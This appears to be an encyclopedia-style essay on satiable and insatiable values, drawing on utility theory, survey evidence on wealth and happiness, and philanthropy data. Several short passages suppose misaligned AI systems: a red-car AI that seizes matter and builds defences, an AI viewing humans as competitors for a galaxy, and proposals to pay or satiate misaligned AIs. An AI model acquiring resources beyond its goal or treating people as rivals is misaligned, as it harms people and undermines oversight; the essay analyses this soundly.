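# Satiable and Insatiable Values in Long-Run Competition for Resources

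## What makes a value satiable or insatiable

A value is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully, as with a thirsty person's wish for water. It is insatiable if more resources always matter appreciably, however much its holder already has, as with a wish for as many happy lives as possible. Philosophers, economists and people who study advanced AI care about the difference because holders of the two kinds of value may have to share the same money, land, energy or, in the long run, stars, and they might not fare equally well.

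Suppose two owners each have 1,000 units of wealth. One wants a good life for a family and its descendants, which the yearly return on 1,000 units can fund. The other wants as many happy beings as possible to exist (or as many paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI). The first owner spends the returns and the second reinvests them. After a thousand years, how much wealth does each owner have, and how well has each done by their own standards?

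### The shapes a value can take

The function v(x) measures how good things are, by an owner's own standard, when x units of resources go to their best use. A linear value has v(x) = kx with k > 0, so twice the resources are exactly twice as good. A value has diminishing returns if each further unit adds less than the one before, so that v(x + 1) − v(x) shrinks as x grows, as it does for log x. The value's curvature is how fast this difference shrinks, which is zero in the linear case. With a convex value, such as x², each unit adds more than the last. A value is bounded if v(x) never exceeds some ceiling B. It is satiable if it has a saturation point s, a limited amount of resources beyond which v(x) equals its ceiling or is so close that the difference hardly matters. The simplest example is min(x/s, 1), which rises linearly to 1 at x = s and then stays flat.

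These numbers are defined by choices between gambles, a method that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose an owner is indifferent between 1,000 units for certain and a gamble that gives a vast fortune with probability p and near-ruin otherwise. Then v(1,000) is a fraction p of the way from the value of near-ruin to the value of the fortune. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, values whole futures this way, with human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

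The table below evaluates six functions at three levels of wealth. The last column gives the highest risk of dropping to 1 unit that an owner of 1,000 units would accept for a chance at 100 billion. Only that column can be compared across rows, because the scale of each function is arbitrary.

| v(x) | 1 unit | 1,000 units | 100 billion units | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x/1,000, 1) | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | none |
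| 1 − 1/x | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99999999999 | 0.1% |
| 1 − 1/x^0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 46% |
| log₁₀ x | 0 | 3 | 11 | 73% |
| x | 1 | 1,000 | 100 billion | 99.999999% |
| x² | 1 | 1 million | 10²² | all but one part in 10¹⁶ |

Logarithmic values have steeply diminishing returns but are still insatiable. With a base-10 logarithm, a tenfold increase in resources adds exactly 1, whether the owner goes from 10 units to 100 or from 10 billion to 100 billion. An owner with linear values would bet nearly everything at terrible odds, and repeated bets of this kind can ruin them. Forethought calls convex values "ultra-fanatical" because their holders would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster, and it sets these values aside as very implausible.

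### Ceilings that nobody reaches

A ceiling does not make a value satiable. The second and third rows are both bounded power functions with a ceiling of 1, but they approach it at very different rates. With 1 − 1/x, a thousand units give 99.9% of the maximum value. With 1 − 1/x^0.1, they give half, and reaching 99% takes 10²⁰ units. Both functions keep rising without reaching the ceiling, so an owner with either value would always choose more over less if getting more required no sacrifice.

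Forethought argues that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can affect only a tiny stretch of the curve, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For example, if v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K) and K is 10¹⁵ units, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 doubles the value to within about a trillionth, and even 100 billion units reach only 0.01% of the ceiling. The owner's value is bounded, but it behaves like a linear one in every choice the owner will actually face.

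If K is 100, the same formula falls short of its ceiling by less than 0.005% at 1,000 units. At 100 billion units, the shortfall is a decimal with more than 400 million zeros after the point. Because the shortfall never reaches zero, a rich owner with this curve would always accept a free unit, but would take no noticeable risk to get one. Economists call the curve constant absolute risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend it as a target for AI systems, partly so that people could pay a misaligned system to cooperate.

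So satiability depends on the scale at which a function levels off, as well as on its shape. Any rising bounded function comes within 1% of its least upper bound at some amount of resources, but the value is satiable only if that amount is small compared with the resources available. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that an AI that can be satisfied is not necessarily easy to satisfy. An AI that is content with a single galaxy has a satiable value, but it may still regard humans as competitors for that galaxy.

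### The term "resource-satiable", and owners with more than one value

The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), which proposes a fallback in case nobody learns in time how to give a superintelligent AI the values people would want it to have. Bostrom argued that giving human values a little weight might achieve a lot, because some parts of them are "highly resource-satiable". The paper explains the idea mostly by contrast with hedonistic utilitarianism, which is not resource-satiable. That theory measures the goodness of the world by the total happiness in it, so one more happy mind adds the same amount whether it joins 10 others or 10 billion.

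Bostrom cites Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which suggested building AI systems that people could satiate with few resources, as a second-best option if reliably safe systems prove infeasible. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes little, since refusing can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

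People hold many values at once, and someone with both satiable and insatiable values is insatiable overall. *Can the AI be satisfied* observes that a diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen and stop thinking about it at the surface. But the same diver may also want to go on improving the world indefinitely.

Suppose an owner's values are represented by min(y/1,000, 1) + z/1,000,000, where y is the number of units spent on family and z is the number spent on a cause whose value grows linearly with spending. Each of the first 1,000 units adds a thousand times more value if spent on the family, so the family gets all of them, and every later unit goes to the cause. An owner with 100 billion units spends 99.999999% of them on the cause, but someone who knew the owner only when they had 1,000 units or fewer would have seen them spend everything on their family.

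Instead of adding values, Bostrom's paper combines them with the formula U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ may be unbounded and U₂ runs from 0 to 1. (This leaves out a small correction term and the case where U₁ is negative.) With γ = 0.1, an agent would give up about 9% of U₁, however large U₁ had become, to raise U₂ from 0 to 1. The parent in the additive example would give up at most a million units for the family, which is 0.001% of a fortune of 100 billion. So how much someone would sacrifice for a bounded value when rich depends on how it combines with their other values, and we can't infer much from the bound alone.

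### Four things that satiability is not

Impatience is about when an owner wants things. An owner who discounts the future ranks plans by the sum over all years t of δᵗ · v(xₜ), where δ sets the patience and v the curvature, and either can change without the other. A trust that must keep one family comfortable for ten thousand years, and weighs the last year as heavily as the first, is patient and satiable. Someone who thinks twice as many happy beings are twice as good, but discounts at 5% a year, is impatient and linear. For that person, a happy being a thousand years from now counts for less than a billionth of a trillionth of one today, and if savings earn only 1%, the best plan is to spend everything at once. Patience can also change while wants stay the same. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that life extension could make many more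 people patient, since they might live to enjoy benefits that take a very long time to arrive.

Whether a value is satiable does not depend on whether it is selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines people who, without trade, would each spend everything they own on "self-sims", simulated copies of themselves. If each further copy matters as much as the last, that value is selfish and linear. The wish that every human have a decent income is altruistic but has a saturation point. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings, could pay everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of its output.

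Whether a value is satiable also doesn't depend on the ability of whoever holds it. An amateur who computes the digits of π by hand, and always wants one more, has an insatiable aim but little ability to pursue it. A superintelligent machine whose only aim is that one particular car be red would reach its saturation point with about enough paint for one car, despite its enormous ability.

That machine might still use far more than the paint. *Can the AI be satisfied*, the source of the red car example, argues that the machine could spend extra energy checking that the car really was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. This is instrumental demand, which is demand for resources as a means to something else, here certainty and security. The argument is sound but has a limit. If the car is already 99.9% certain to stay red, all the matter in the universe can add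 at most 0.1% of the value at stake, so even a modest drawback or danger in seizing that matter would outweigh the gain. If seizing it has no downside, the machine has no reason to stop. The opposite combination also exists. Someone who wants as much wilderness as possible left untouched has a use for every hectare on Earth but, where the law protects the land, needs very few resources to keep it that way.

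### Resource share and degree of satisfaction

In the example of the two owners, suppose that reinvested wealth grows by 1% a year and that nobody robs or taxes anyone. After a thousand years, the second owner's fortune has grown about 21,000-fold, to 21 million units, while the family still has its 1,000.

A value's resource share is x/X, where x is the amount of resources it controls and X is the total. Its degree of satisfaction is v(x)/v(X), which measures how close it comes to the best outcome by its own standard, with v set to 0 at the worst outcome. The family's share has dropped from 50% to about 0.005%, but its degree of satisfaction is still 100%. In general, a value of the form min(x/s, 1) needs only the share s/X to be fully satisfied, and that share approaches zero as X grows.

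For a linear value, the two measures are equal because kx/kX = x/X. The second owner scores 99.995% on both. This also makes linear values very hard to satisfy with a small share of the available resources. Forethought puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth.

If the second owner is impatient and spends the whole fortune in the first year, the family ends up with 100% of what is left, but its degree of satisfaction does not change.

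Shulman and Bostrom apply the distinction to a whole civilisation in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to digital minds that turn them into welfare far more efficiently, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. By a total utilitarian standard, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. They suggest that by an ordinary human standard it may be at least 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because total resources would be so many times larger than today's.

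The argument depends on the second figure, which is much less well supported than the first. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on the EA Forum, objects that the figure presumably rests on diminishing returns to wealth but that the paper never spells this out. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted this premise because a rich enough civilisation might invent new and expensive routes to very high well-being. That would raise s, perhaps by a lot, and so narrow the gap between share and satisfaction. Whether human wants saturate at modest levels is an empirical question.

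Where s is small, almost all of the value comes from the first few resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether it gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% might then matter little, as long as it gives something. They call a guaranteed small floor of this kind "epsilon-magnanimity". It applies on the condition that the values concerned face no direct opposition and compete with others only for resources. The family's 100% depends on that condition. If its members also care how the happy beings next door came to exist, or whether all of them really are happy, part of what they want depends on the owner of the other 99.995%, and another thousand units would not secure it.

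## Whether human wants saturate at modest levels

In the example of the two owners, the family's saturation point of 1,000 units was an assumption. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar assumption about real people when they suggest that 0.01% of a vast economy could be at least 90% as good for humans as all of it. Psychologists have tested the idea by asking people how much they want and how they feel, and economists have tested it by looking at what the rich do with their money. The results are hard to reconcile.

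### Keynes's two classes of needs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough that they would rather put further effort into non-economic purposes, and he imagined a fifteen-hour working week. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

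Growth that everyone shares can't satisfy a want for rank. If someone's satisfaction depends on x/m, where x is their own income and m is the average, an eightfold rise in all incomes doesn't change it. Strict rank is more restrictive, since only one of a hundred neighbours can be the richest, and anyone who moves up a place pushes someone else down. Economists call such wants positional. They can have a ceiling, because nobody ranks above first, but no fixed amount of resources is always enough to reach it, because the amount needed rises with what others own. The family whose share fell from 50% to 0.005% stays fully satisfied only if none of its members mind being 21,000 times poorer than the neighbour.

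Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, looked for positional wants among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They reasoned that if only relative income matters, people in richer counties should on average be no happier than people in poorer ones. Higher relative and absolute income were both associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. This fits Keynes's division between absolute and relative needs fairly well.

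Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown by roughly as much as Keynes predicted, yet full-time employees there still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Positional wants could explain this, but so could a steady supply of new things to buy.

### Asking people how much they want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would have in it. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that participants chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery so that thoughts of long hours, risky investments or crime would not influence their answers. The odds were the same for every prize, and the prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner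 the richest person in the world.

The share of participants who chose the maximum, $100 billion, ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. A country's level of economic development made no difference. People who chose the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power and success.

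It is odd that some people chose smaller prizes when the bigger ones required nothing more from them. Even a satiable person has no obvious reason to choose less, since someone fully satisfied by $10 million could take $100 billion and give the rest away. Those who chose less must have seen something bad in so large a fortune, or taken the question to be about what they need for their own lives. If they were thinking only of their own needs, the survey measures a saturation point for personal comfort and leaves out anything else they care about. Bain reports that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

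People who already have millions give less reassuring answers. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed a survey of 2,026 people in 17 countries, each worth at least $1 million, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. About 37% of those asked said that no increase in wealth would raise their rating by even one point, which could mean that they had enough or that no realistic sum would help. Most of the others were asked how much they would need to reach a perfect 10, and their most common answer was ten times their current wealth. The pattern was the same for people with $1 million and people with more than $10 million. Many of these millionaires seemed to want more than the sum that most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants thought would be plenty. They were probably wrong about how much happier more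 wealth would make them, since average happiness across the four wealth bands ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03.

The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants grow as fast as incomes. He used US surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. As incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more than they had. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants and that about a third of people had none.

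But someone who owns everything on a list of ten goods can't report wanting an eleventh, so the rich will report fewer unfulfilled wants whether or not they are satisfied. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, accepts that the list is too short and points to broader questions in the same surveys. Only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, which is better evidence against universal insatiability. The proportion also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the amount people regard as enough can shift within two decades.

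### Income and happiness

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a US survey that asked whether people had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in well-being. A phone app collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed US adults, prompting them at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110). The participants were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the national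 distribution.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), found a plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people, whose misery stopped easing once income reached about $100,000. Among the happiest 30%, well-being rose faster above $100,000 than below it. They traced the disagreement to the 2010 study's yes-or-no questions. High earners gave the most positive answer 89% of the time, so the questions could detect unhappiness but hardly distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

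Even the remaining plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint team took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it, and fitted lines on either side that didn't have to meet. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a single straight line fit about as well, and any flattening came only after $200,000, where there are few observations. The whole effect is also small, with median happiness about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000 on a 100-point scale. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of US time-use diaries and a German household panel that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

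Logarithmic values are insatiable despite steeply diminishing returns. Here, income doubles about four times between $15,000 and $250,000, and each doubling is worth roughly 1.2 points. The first doubling requires an extra $15,000 a year, while going from $250,000 to $500,000 requires an extra $250,000 for the same gain. For wants to be satiable, further doublings would have to become nearly worthless. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that a proportional rise in income has its largest effect near $665 a year, with smaller but still positive effects above that. The true curve may therefore be flatter than a logarithm without ever becoming level.

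Killingsworth has since studied much richer people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, his *Money and Happiness* compares the life satisfaction of about 33,000 working Americans with that of two wealthy groups from earlier research, one of millionaires and one from the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. On a seven-point scale, low earners averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6. CBS News reported that people earning about $500,000 averaged above 5.

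I would normally expect a gap that large to continue among the wealthy themselves, and it mostly doesn't.

 

In the first of the two surveys Donnelly and colleagues analysed, average satisfaction stayed between 5.79 and 5.97 across wealth bands from $1.5–2.9 million to over $15 million. Part of the jump between high earners and millionaires may therefore come from comparing different surveys. The Forbes evidence is also thin, since the only such sample Donnelly and colleagues knew of had 49 people. A plateau may still exist at a higher level, and The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?* reports that Killingsworth's next study will look for one.

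All these studies measure feelings or satisfaction, whereas the function v(x) from the previous section depends on which gambles a person would accept. The two can differ because people may want money for purposes that barely affect their mood.

### What the rich do with their money

If $10 million were enough for most people, we might expect those who have it to stop accumulating. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) used three US household surveys to estimate that saving rates ranged from zero in the bottom fifth of the income distribution to more than 25% in the top fifth. Milton Friedman had argued that such patterns are misleading, because people save more in unusually good years to prepare for worse ones. Dynan and colleagues also used signs of lasting income, such as education and earnings in other years, and still found that the rich save a larger fraction of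 their income.

The high saving rate of the rich doesn't settle whether they are satiable. It could be a sign of satisfied wants, since a household with no further use for consumption would spend up to its saturation point and save the rest. It could also come from an unlimited want for wealth, or from fear of medical bills and lost income, an explanation for which Dynan and colleagues found some support. They also note that the overall US saving rate did not rise over a century of dramatic growth. If people ran out of things to buy at some fixed level of income, the country should have saved a larger share of its income as it grew richer. It seems more likely that what people regard as enough rose along with average income.

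Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, asked what the richest households save for. If they were saving for their own later spending, they would put much of their wealth into annuities, which pay an income until death and leave nothing behind. Counting Social Security and home equity, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in that form, but the richest 1% held only 10%. They did not seem to be saving for their heirs either. Just 2% of the richest households gave an inheritance as their main reason to save, and essentially none of the childless elderly rich said they spent more than their income. Carroll concluded that the rich want wealth for itself, or for the power and status that come with unspent money. Keynes had called this the love of money as a possession and hoped that people would one day treat it as a mental illness.

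In Carroll's model, a household splits its lifetime wealth between consumption c and retained wealth w so as to maximise

c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (w + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α).

A household divides its resources best when the last unit is worth the same whether consumed or held as wealth, so c^(−ρ) = (w + γ)^(−α). If ρ is greater than α, the value of an extra unit falls faster for consumption than for wealth. For example, if ρ = 2, γ = 1 and α = 1 (which makes the wealth term in the utility function a logarithm), then c = √(w + 1). A household with 1 unit consumes it all, one with 109 units consumes 10, and one with 10,099 units consumes 100. The share consumed falls from 100% to 9% and then to 1%. The rest is held as wealth, and the want for wealth has no saturation point. If that want is for status, it is one of Keynes's relative needs.

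A person's fortune can grow without their wanting more. Van Langenhove finds that capital gains make up most of the saving among the wealthy. Because this measure counts gains as saving, a founder whose shares triple in value has "saved" a large sum without deciding to do anything.

### Goods that money cannot buy yet

The wealth at which a person's wants saturate depends on what is for sale. Nobody could buy antibiotics at any price in 1800, and a rich person who felt fully satisfied then might have paid a great deal for them once they existed. New technology can raise the saturation point by adding things to buy, or lower it by making things cheaper, as later happened with antibiotics.

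The wealth a person needs grows much more slowly than their lifespan, as long as investments keep earning returns. At a 2% return, an income of $200,000 a year costs about $5.5 million for 40 years and $10 million forever. But returns can't continue forever if the supply of matter and energy is finite. Once growth stops, a person living on a fixed stock of resources needs ten thousand times as much for a million years as for a century.

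Wanting copies of oneself could raise the saturation point much further. Someone who wants a thousand copies, each with $200,000 a year forever, needs $10 billion at the same rate of return, which is still a saturation point. Anyone who valued copies linearly, like the imagined buyers of self-sims in the previous section, would have no saturation point. Nobody knows how many people would want copies, and we can't tell from Bain and Bongiorno's results because they asked about money in a world where it can't buy copies.

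Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a further reason to distrust present wants as a guide to future ones. People with very different values now agree on wanting health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, where they agree much less. Some may stay human, while others enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers and then modify those minds. People who can rewrite their own wants can also raise or lower the level at which those wants saturate.

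### Fortunes a million times larger

The income studies support steeply diminishing returns up to a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but very different curves fit that range almost equally well. The table below compares three of them, each set to match the five-point difference in happiness between $15,000 and $250,000. Each entry is the gain in happiness, in points, over the level at $15,000.

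| Curve | $60,000 a year | $250,000 | $10 million | $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 29.6 |
| Bounded, with a ceiling of 20.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| Logarithmic up to $10 million, then flat | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Between $15,000 and $250,000, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 points, which would be very hard to detect in a survey. At an income a million times larger, they differ by up to 18 points. Only the third curve has a saturation point that anyone alive today could reach. The first curve can't hold indefinitely on a scale that stops at 100, since someone who scores 70 at $250,000 would reach the top at about $5 trillion a year. But that ceiling may reflect the limits of the questionnaire more than the limits of what people could enjoy.

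The best evidence that people's desire for personal comfort can be satisfied, at least with today's goods, is that most people in most countries say $10 million or less would be enough for their ideal life. Giving that much to each of 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, or nearly 700 years of current world output. If the economy grew a millionfold, it would take less than 0.1% of one year's output. The people who chose $100 billion might still have a use for the remaining output, and so might anyone in the majority who also cares about something beyond their own ideal life.

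## Aggregative moral views and other human values that keep wanting more

Total utilitarians think an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Even after a vastly richer economy had given each person $10 million, total utilitarians would spend everything left over on creating more happy people.

### From satiable lives to an insatiable sum

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star can sustain 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster can sustain 10²³ of them. It could support far more simulated minds. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. On these figures, every second of delay in settling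 the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential biological lives, or about 10²⁹ simulated ones.

Both estimates multiply lives per star by the number of stars, so doubling the stars doubles the lives. This is why total utilitarianism is linear in resources. Forethought notes that this proportionality can fail at small scales, where a larger civilisation may gain from specialisation and trade, but that the universe looks much the same everywhere at very large scales.

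The best-known conclusion of Bostrom's paper is that utilitarians should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Linearity also explains this. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes no more than about 1% of what they offer. For a linear value, losing 1% of all resources is as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything.

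Total well-being can keep growing with resources even if no one has endless wants. Suppose a life supported by r units of resources has a well-being of ln r, so that a life on one unit is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If N people share X units equally, the sum of their well-being is N · ln(X/N). When N is fixed, the sum grows very slowly with X. When N can vary, the sum is greatest if each person gets e (about 2.72) units, because well-being per unit, (ln r)/r, peaks at r = e. There are then X/e people with a well-being of exactly 1 each, so the sum grows in proportion to X.

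| Resources | Sum of well-being, 1,000 people | Sum of well-being, best population size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million units | 6,908 | 367,879 |
| 1 billion units | 13,816 | 367.9 million |

A thousand times more resources only doubles the sum for the fixed population, but it multiplies the sum by a thousand if the population can grow. The same is true if each life has a true saturation point, because once everyone has reached it, the next unit can go to someone new. The larger population has the higher sum even though its members are worse off. With a million units, each of the 1,000 people has a well-being of 6.9, while each of the 367,879 has only 1. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the extreme version of this result the "repugnant conclusion", and many people reject the total view because of it.

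Bostrom points out that someone can reach the same conclusion without being a utilitarian. They may value friendship, noble character and beauty as well as happiness, as long as they don't value a good life less because many others already have one or because it comes later. They don't have to meet this condition fully. If they also care about diversity, each new life may add less of it than the last, but if a significant part of what they value keeps adding up, that part will dominate once the number of lives is large.

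### Moral views that may saturate

On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being per person. If everyone alive has a well-being of 1, adding n people at 1.5 raises the average, but to less than 1.5 however large n is, so raising the existing people to 2 is better. The philosophers Tarsney and Thomas make the general point in the journal *Ergo* that, as n grows, the stakes almost always become astronomical if value is additive across lives, but need not if it isn't. The average can still rise as each person gets richer, so on this view extra resources stop adding value only if they stop improving individual lives.

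How much an average utilitarian values adding people also depends on who else exists. If B beings with an average well-being of m live beyond our reach, adding n people with well-being w changes the universal average by n(w − m)/(B + n). When n is tiny compared with B, this change is almost exactly proportional to n. An average utilitarian who believed the universe was heavily populated would therefore want as many lives with well-being above m as possible, and would behave much like a total utilitarian who sets a higher bar for a life worth adding.

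Person-affecting views limit moral concern mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that, on such a view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, far below a loss of 10²⁹ lives a second. The number of beneficiaries is fixed, so the view is satiable if each person can benefit from only a limited amount of resources.

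Sharing the supercluster among 8 billion people would give each of them more than a thousand stars. Bostrom doubts that human wants must saturate, and people that rich might expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. If the extra years never become nearly worthless, a person-affecting view can give as much reason to acquire resources as total utilitarianism does.

A third possibility is a low ceiling on the good that humanity itself can do. For example, if n stars with happy civilisations have the value 1 − 2^(−n), one star achieves half of the maximum and ten achieve 99.9%. Forethought shows that how easily such a view can be satiated depends a lot on its treatment of bad things. Suppose good and bad each follow this curve separately, and the bad is subtracted from the good. A civilisation that fills 10²² stars with happiness and one with suffering then scores only 1 −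 0.5 = 0.5.

Someone with this view needs very few resources to create enough good, so their demand for resources to use is satiable. But their demand for control over what others do is hardly satiable, because they have a reason to police every star in reach. They could avoid this by subtracting bad from good before applying the curve, so that one terrible star among 10²² would make no noticeable difference. Forethought finds that version implausible too, because when vast amounts of good and bad almost cancel out, one more star of happy lives could move the future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

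### How great wealth shifts spending

Few people are committed utilitarians, but many care a little about strangers. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if such people became millions or billions of times richer. Spending on oneself usually has steeply diminishing returns, while the returns to helping others diminish more slowly or not at all. So even people with a weak altruistic motive can end up spending most of their money on others.

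Suppose someone with a fixed yearly income chooses their own consumption c and altruistic spending a, both in dollars, to maximise

ln c + a/1,000,000.

If a person consumes c dollars a year, and an extra dollar of consumption adds 1/c to their utility while an extra dollar of altruism always adds one millionth, they will spend only on consumption until it reaches $1 million a year. They will then spend every further dollar on altruism.

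| Yearly income | Own consumption | Altruistic spending | Altruistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $100 billion | $1 million | $99.999 billion | 99.999% |

With $100,000, this person values a dollar of consumption ten times as much as a dollar of altruism. If their altruistic motive were a hundred times weaker, they would start giving at $100 million instead of $1 million, and with $100 billion they would still give away 99.9%.

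The value of consumption grows logarithmically, so the desire for it is insatiable. This desire still loses almost all of its share of resources because returns diminish less for the altruistic motive. However, its degree of satisfaction falls much less than its share does. Measured from a baseline of $1 a year, $1 million of consumption gives 55% of the value of $100 billion.

The result depends heavily on altruism being linear. If the person instead maximises ln c + k ln a, they give away the fraction k/(1 + k) at every income. With k = 0.064, that is 6%, whether they have $100,000 or $100 billion. People who give for the satisfaction of having helped, or because their friends expect it, may be closer to this formula. They care about others and always want to give more as they get richer, but the share they give doesn't grow.

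### Selfish and ideological values without a ceiling

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that great wealth will flow to whichever preferences diminish most slowly, but they doubt that these will be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good for them as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. Someone else might want ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. These wishes are all coherent and need not fade as the person gets richer.

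A linear selfish desire can prevent any altruistic spending. Suppose the person in the example can also spend s on copies of themselves, and maximises ln c + a/1,000,000 + s/990,000. They then spend every dollar above $990,000 on copies, and nothing on altruism at any level of wealth. The selfish desire is only 1% stronger than the altruistic one. At an income of $100,000, neither affects what the person does, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which one would determine how they spent a fortune.

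Ideologies can be linear as well. The members of a religion might want as many worshippers of their god as possible, and see a galaxy without any as wasted. Forethought distinguishes such aims from the desire to do whatever is actually good. Someone with that desire would change course on learning that something else was better, whereas a committed believer might refuse to consider the possibility. Superintelligent advice may not help much, since people could choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do now, and ask them only how to put it into practice.

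MacAskill and Moorhouse take current patterns of giving as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and the estimate assumes that billionaires, who hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, gave around a quarter of the total. Within rich countries, the share that people give may even fall as wealth rises.

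Jeff Bezos's recent giving is close to the estimate. According to *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026), the gifts came to less than 0.3% of his stake, which would be less than 6% of a 5% return on that stake. Bezos has also pledged $10 billion, less than 5% of the stake, to his Earth Fund, which has spent about a quarter of the money with four years to go.

The 6% figure is hard to interpret because billionaires save most of their returns. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20–50% of what they spend. On these assumptions, the average of the world's nearly 4,000 billionaires earns about $200 million a year, gives away $12.5 million, consumes between $12.5 million and $50 million, and saves the remaining $140 million or more. The altruistic share will be at least 75% if the owner eventually donates all of those savings, but it will stay near 6% if the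 owner wants wealth for its own sake, as Carroll concluded the rich often do.

To see altruism taking over, we would need to see people give a rising fraction of their wealth. Total giving can increase a lot without that happening. *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning* (Randall, 2026) reports that giving by ultra-wealthy Americans has risen 43% since 2022, but someone who always gives 6% of their wealth would also give 43% more after becoming 43% richer.

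Averages over thousands of billionaires may also be a poor guide to where the money will go. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 29 people hold more than a quarter of all billionaire wealth, up from 7% in 2017. If wealth stays that concentrated, its eventual use may depend on which wants diminish most slowly in a few dozen people.

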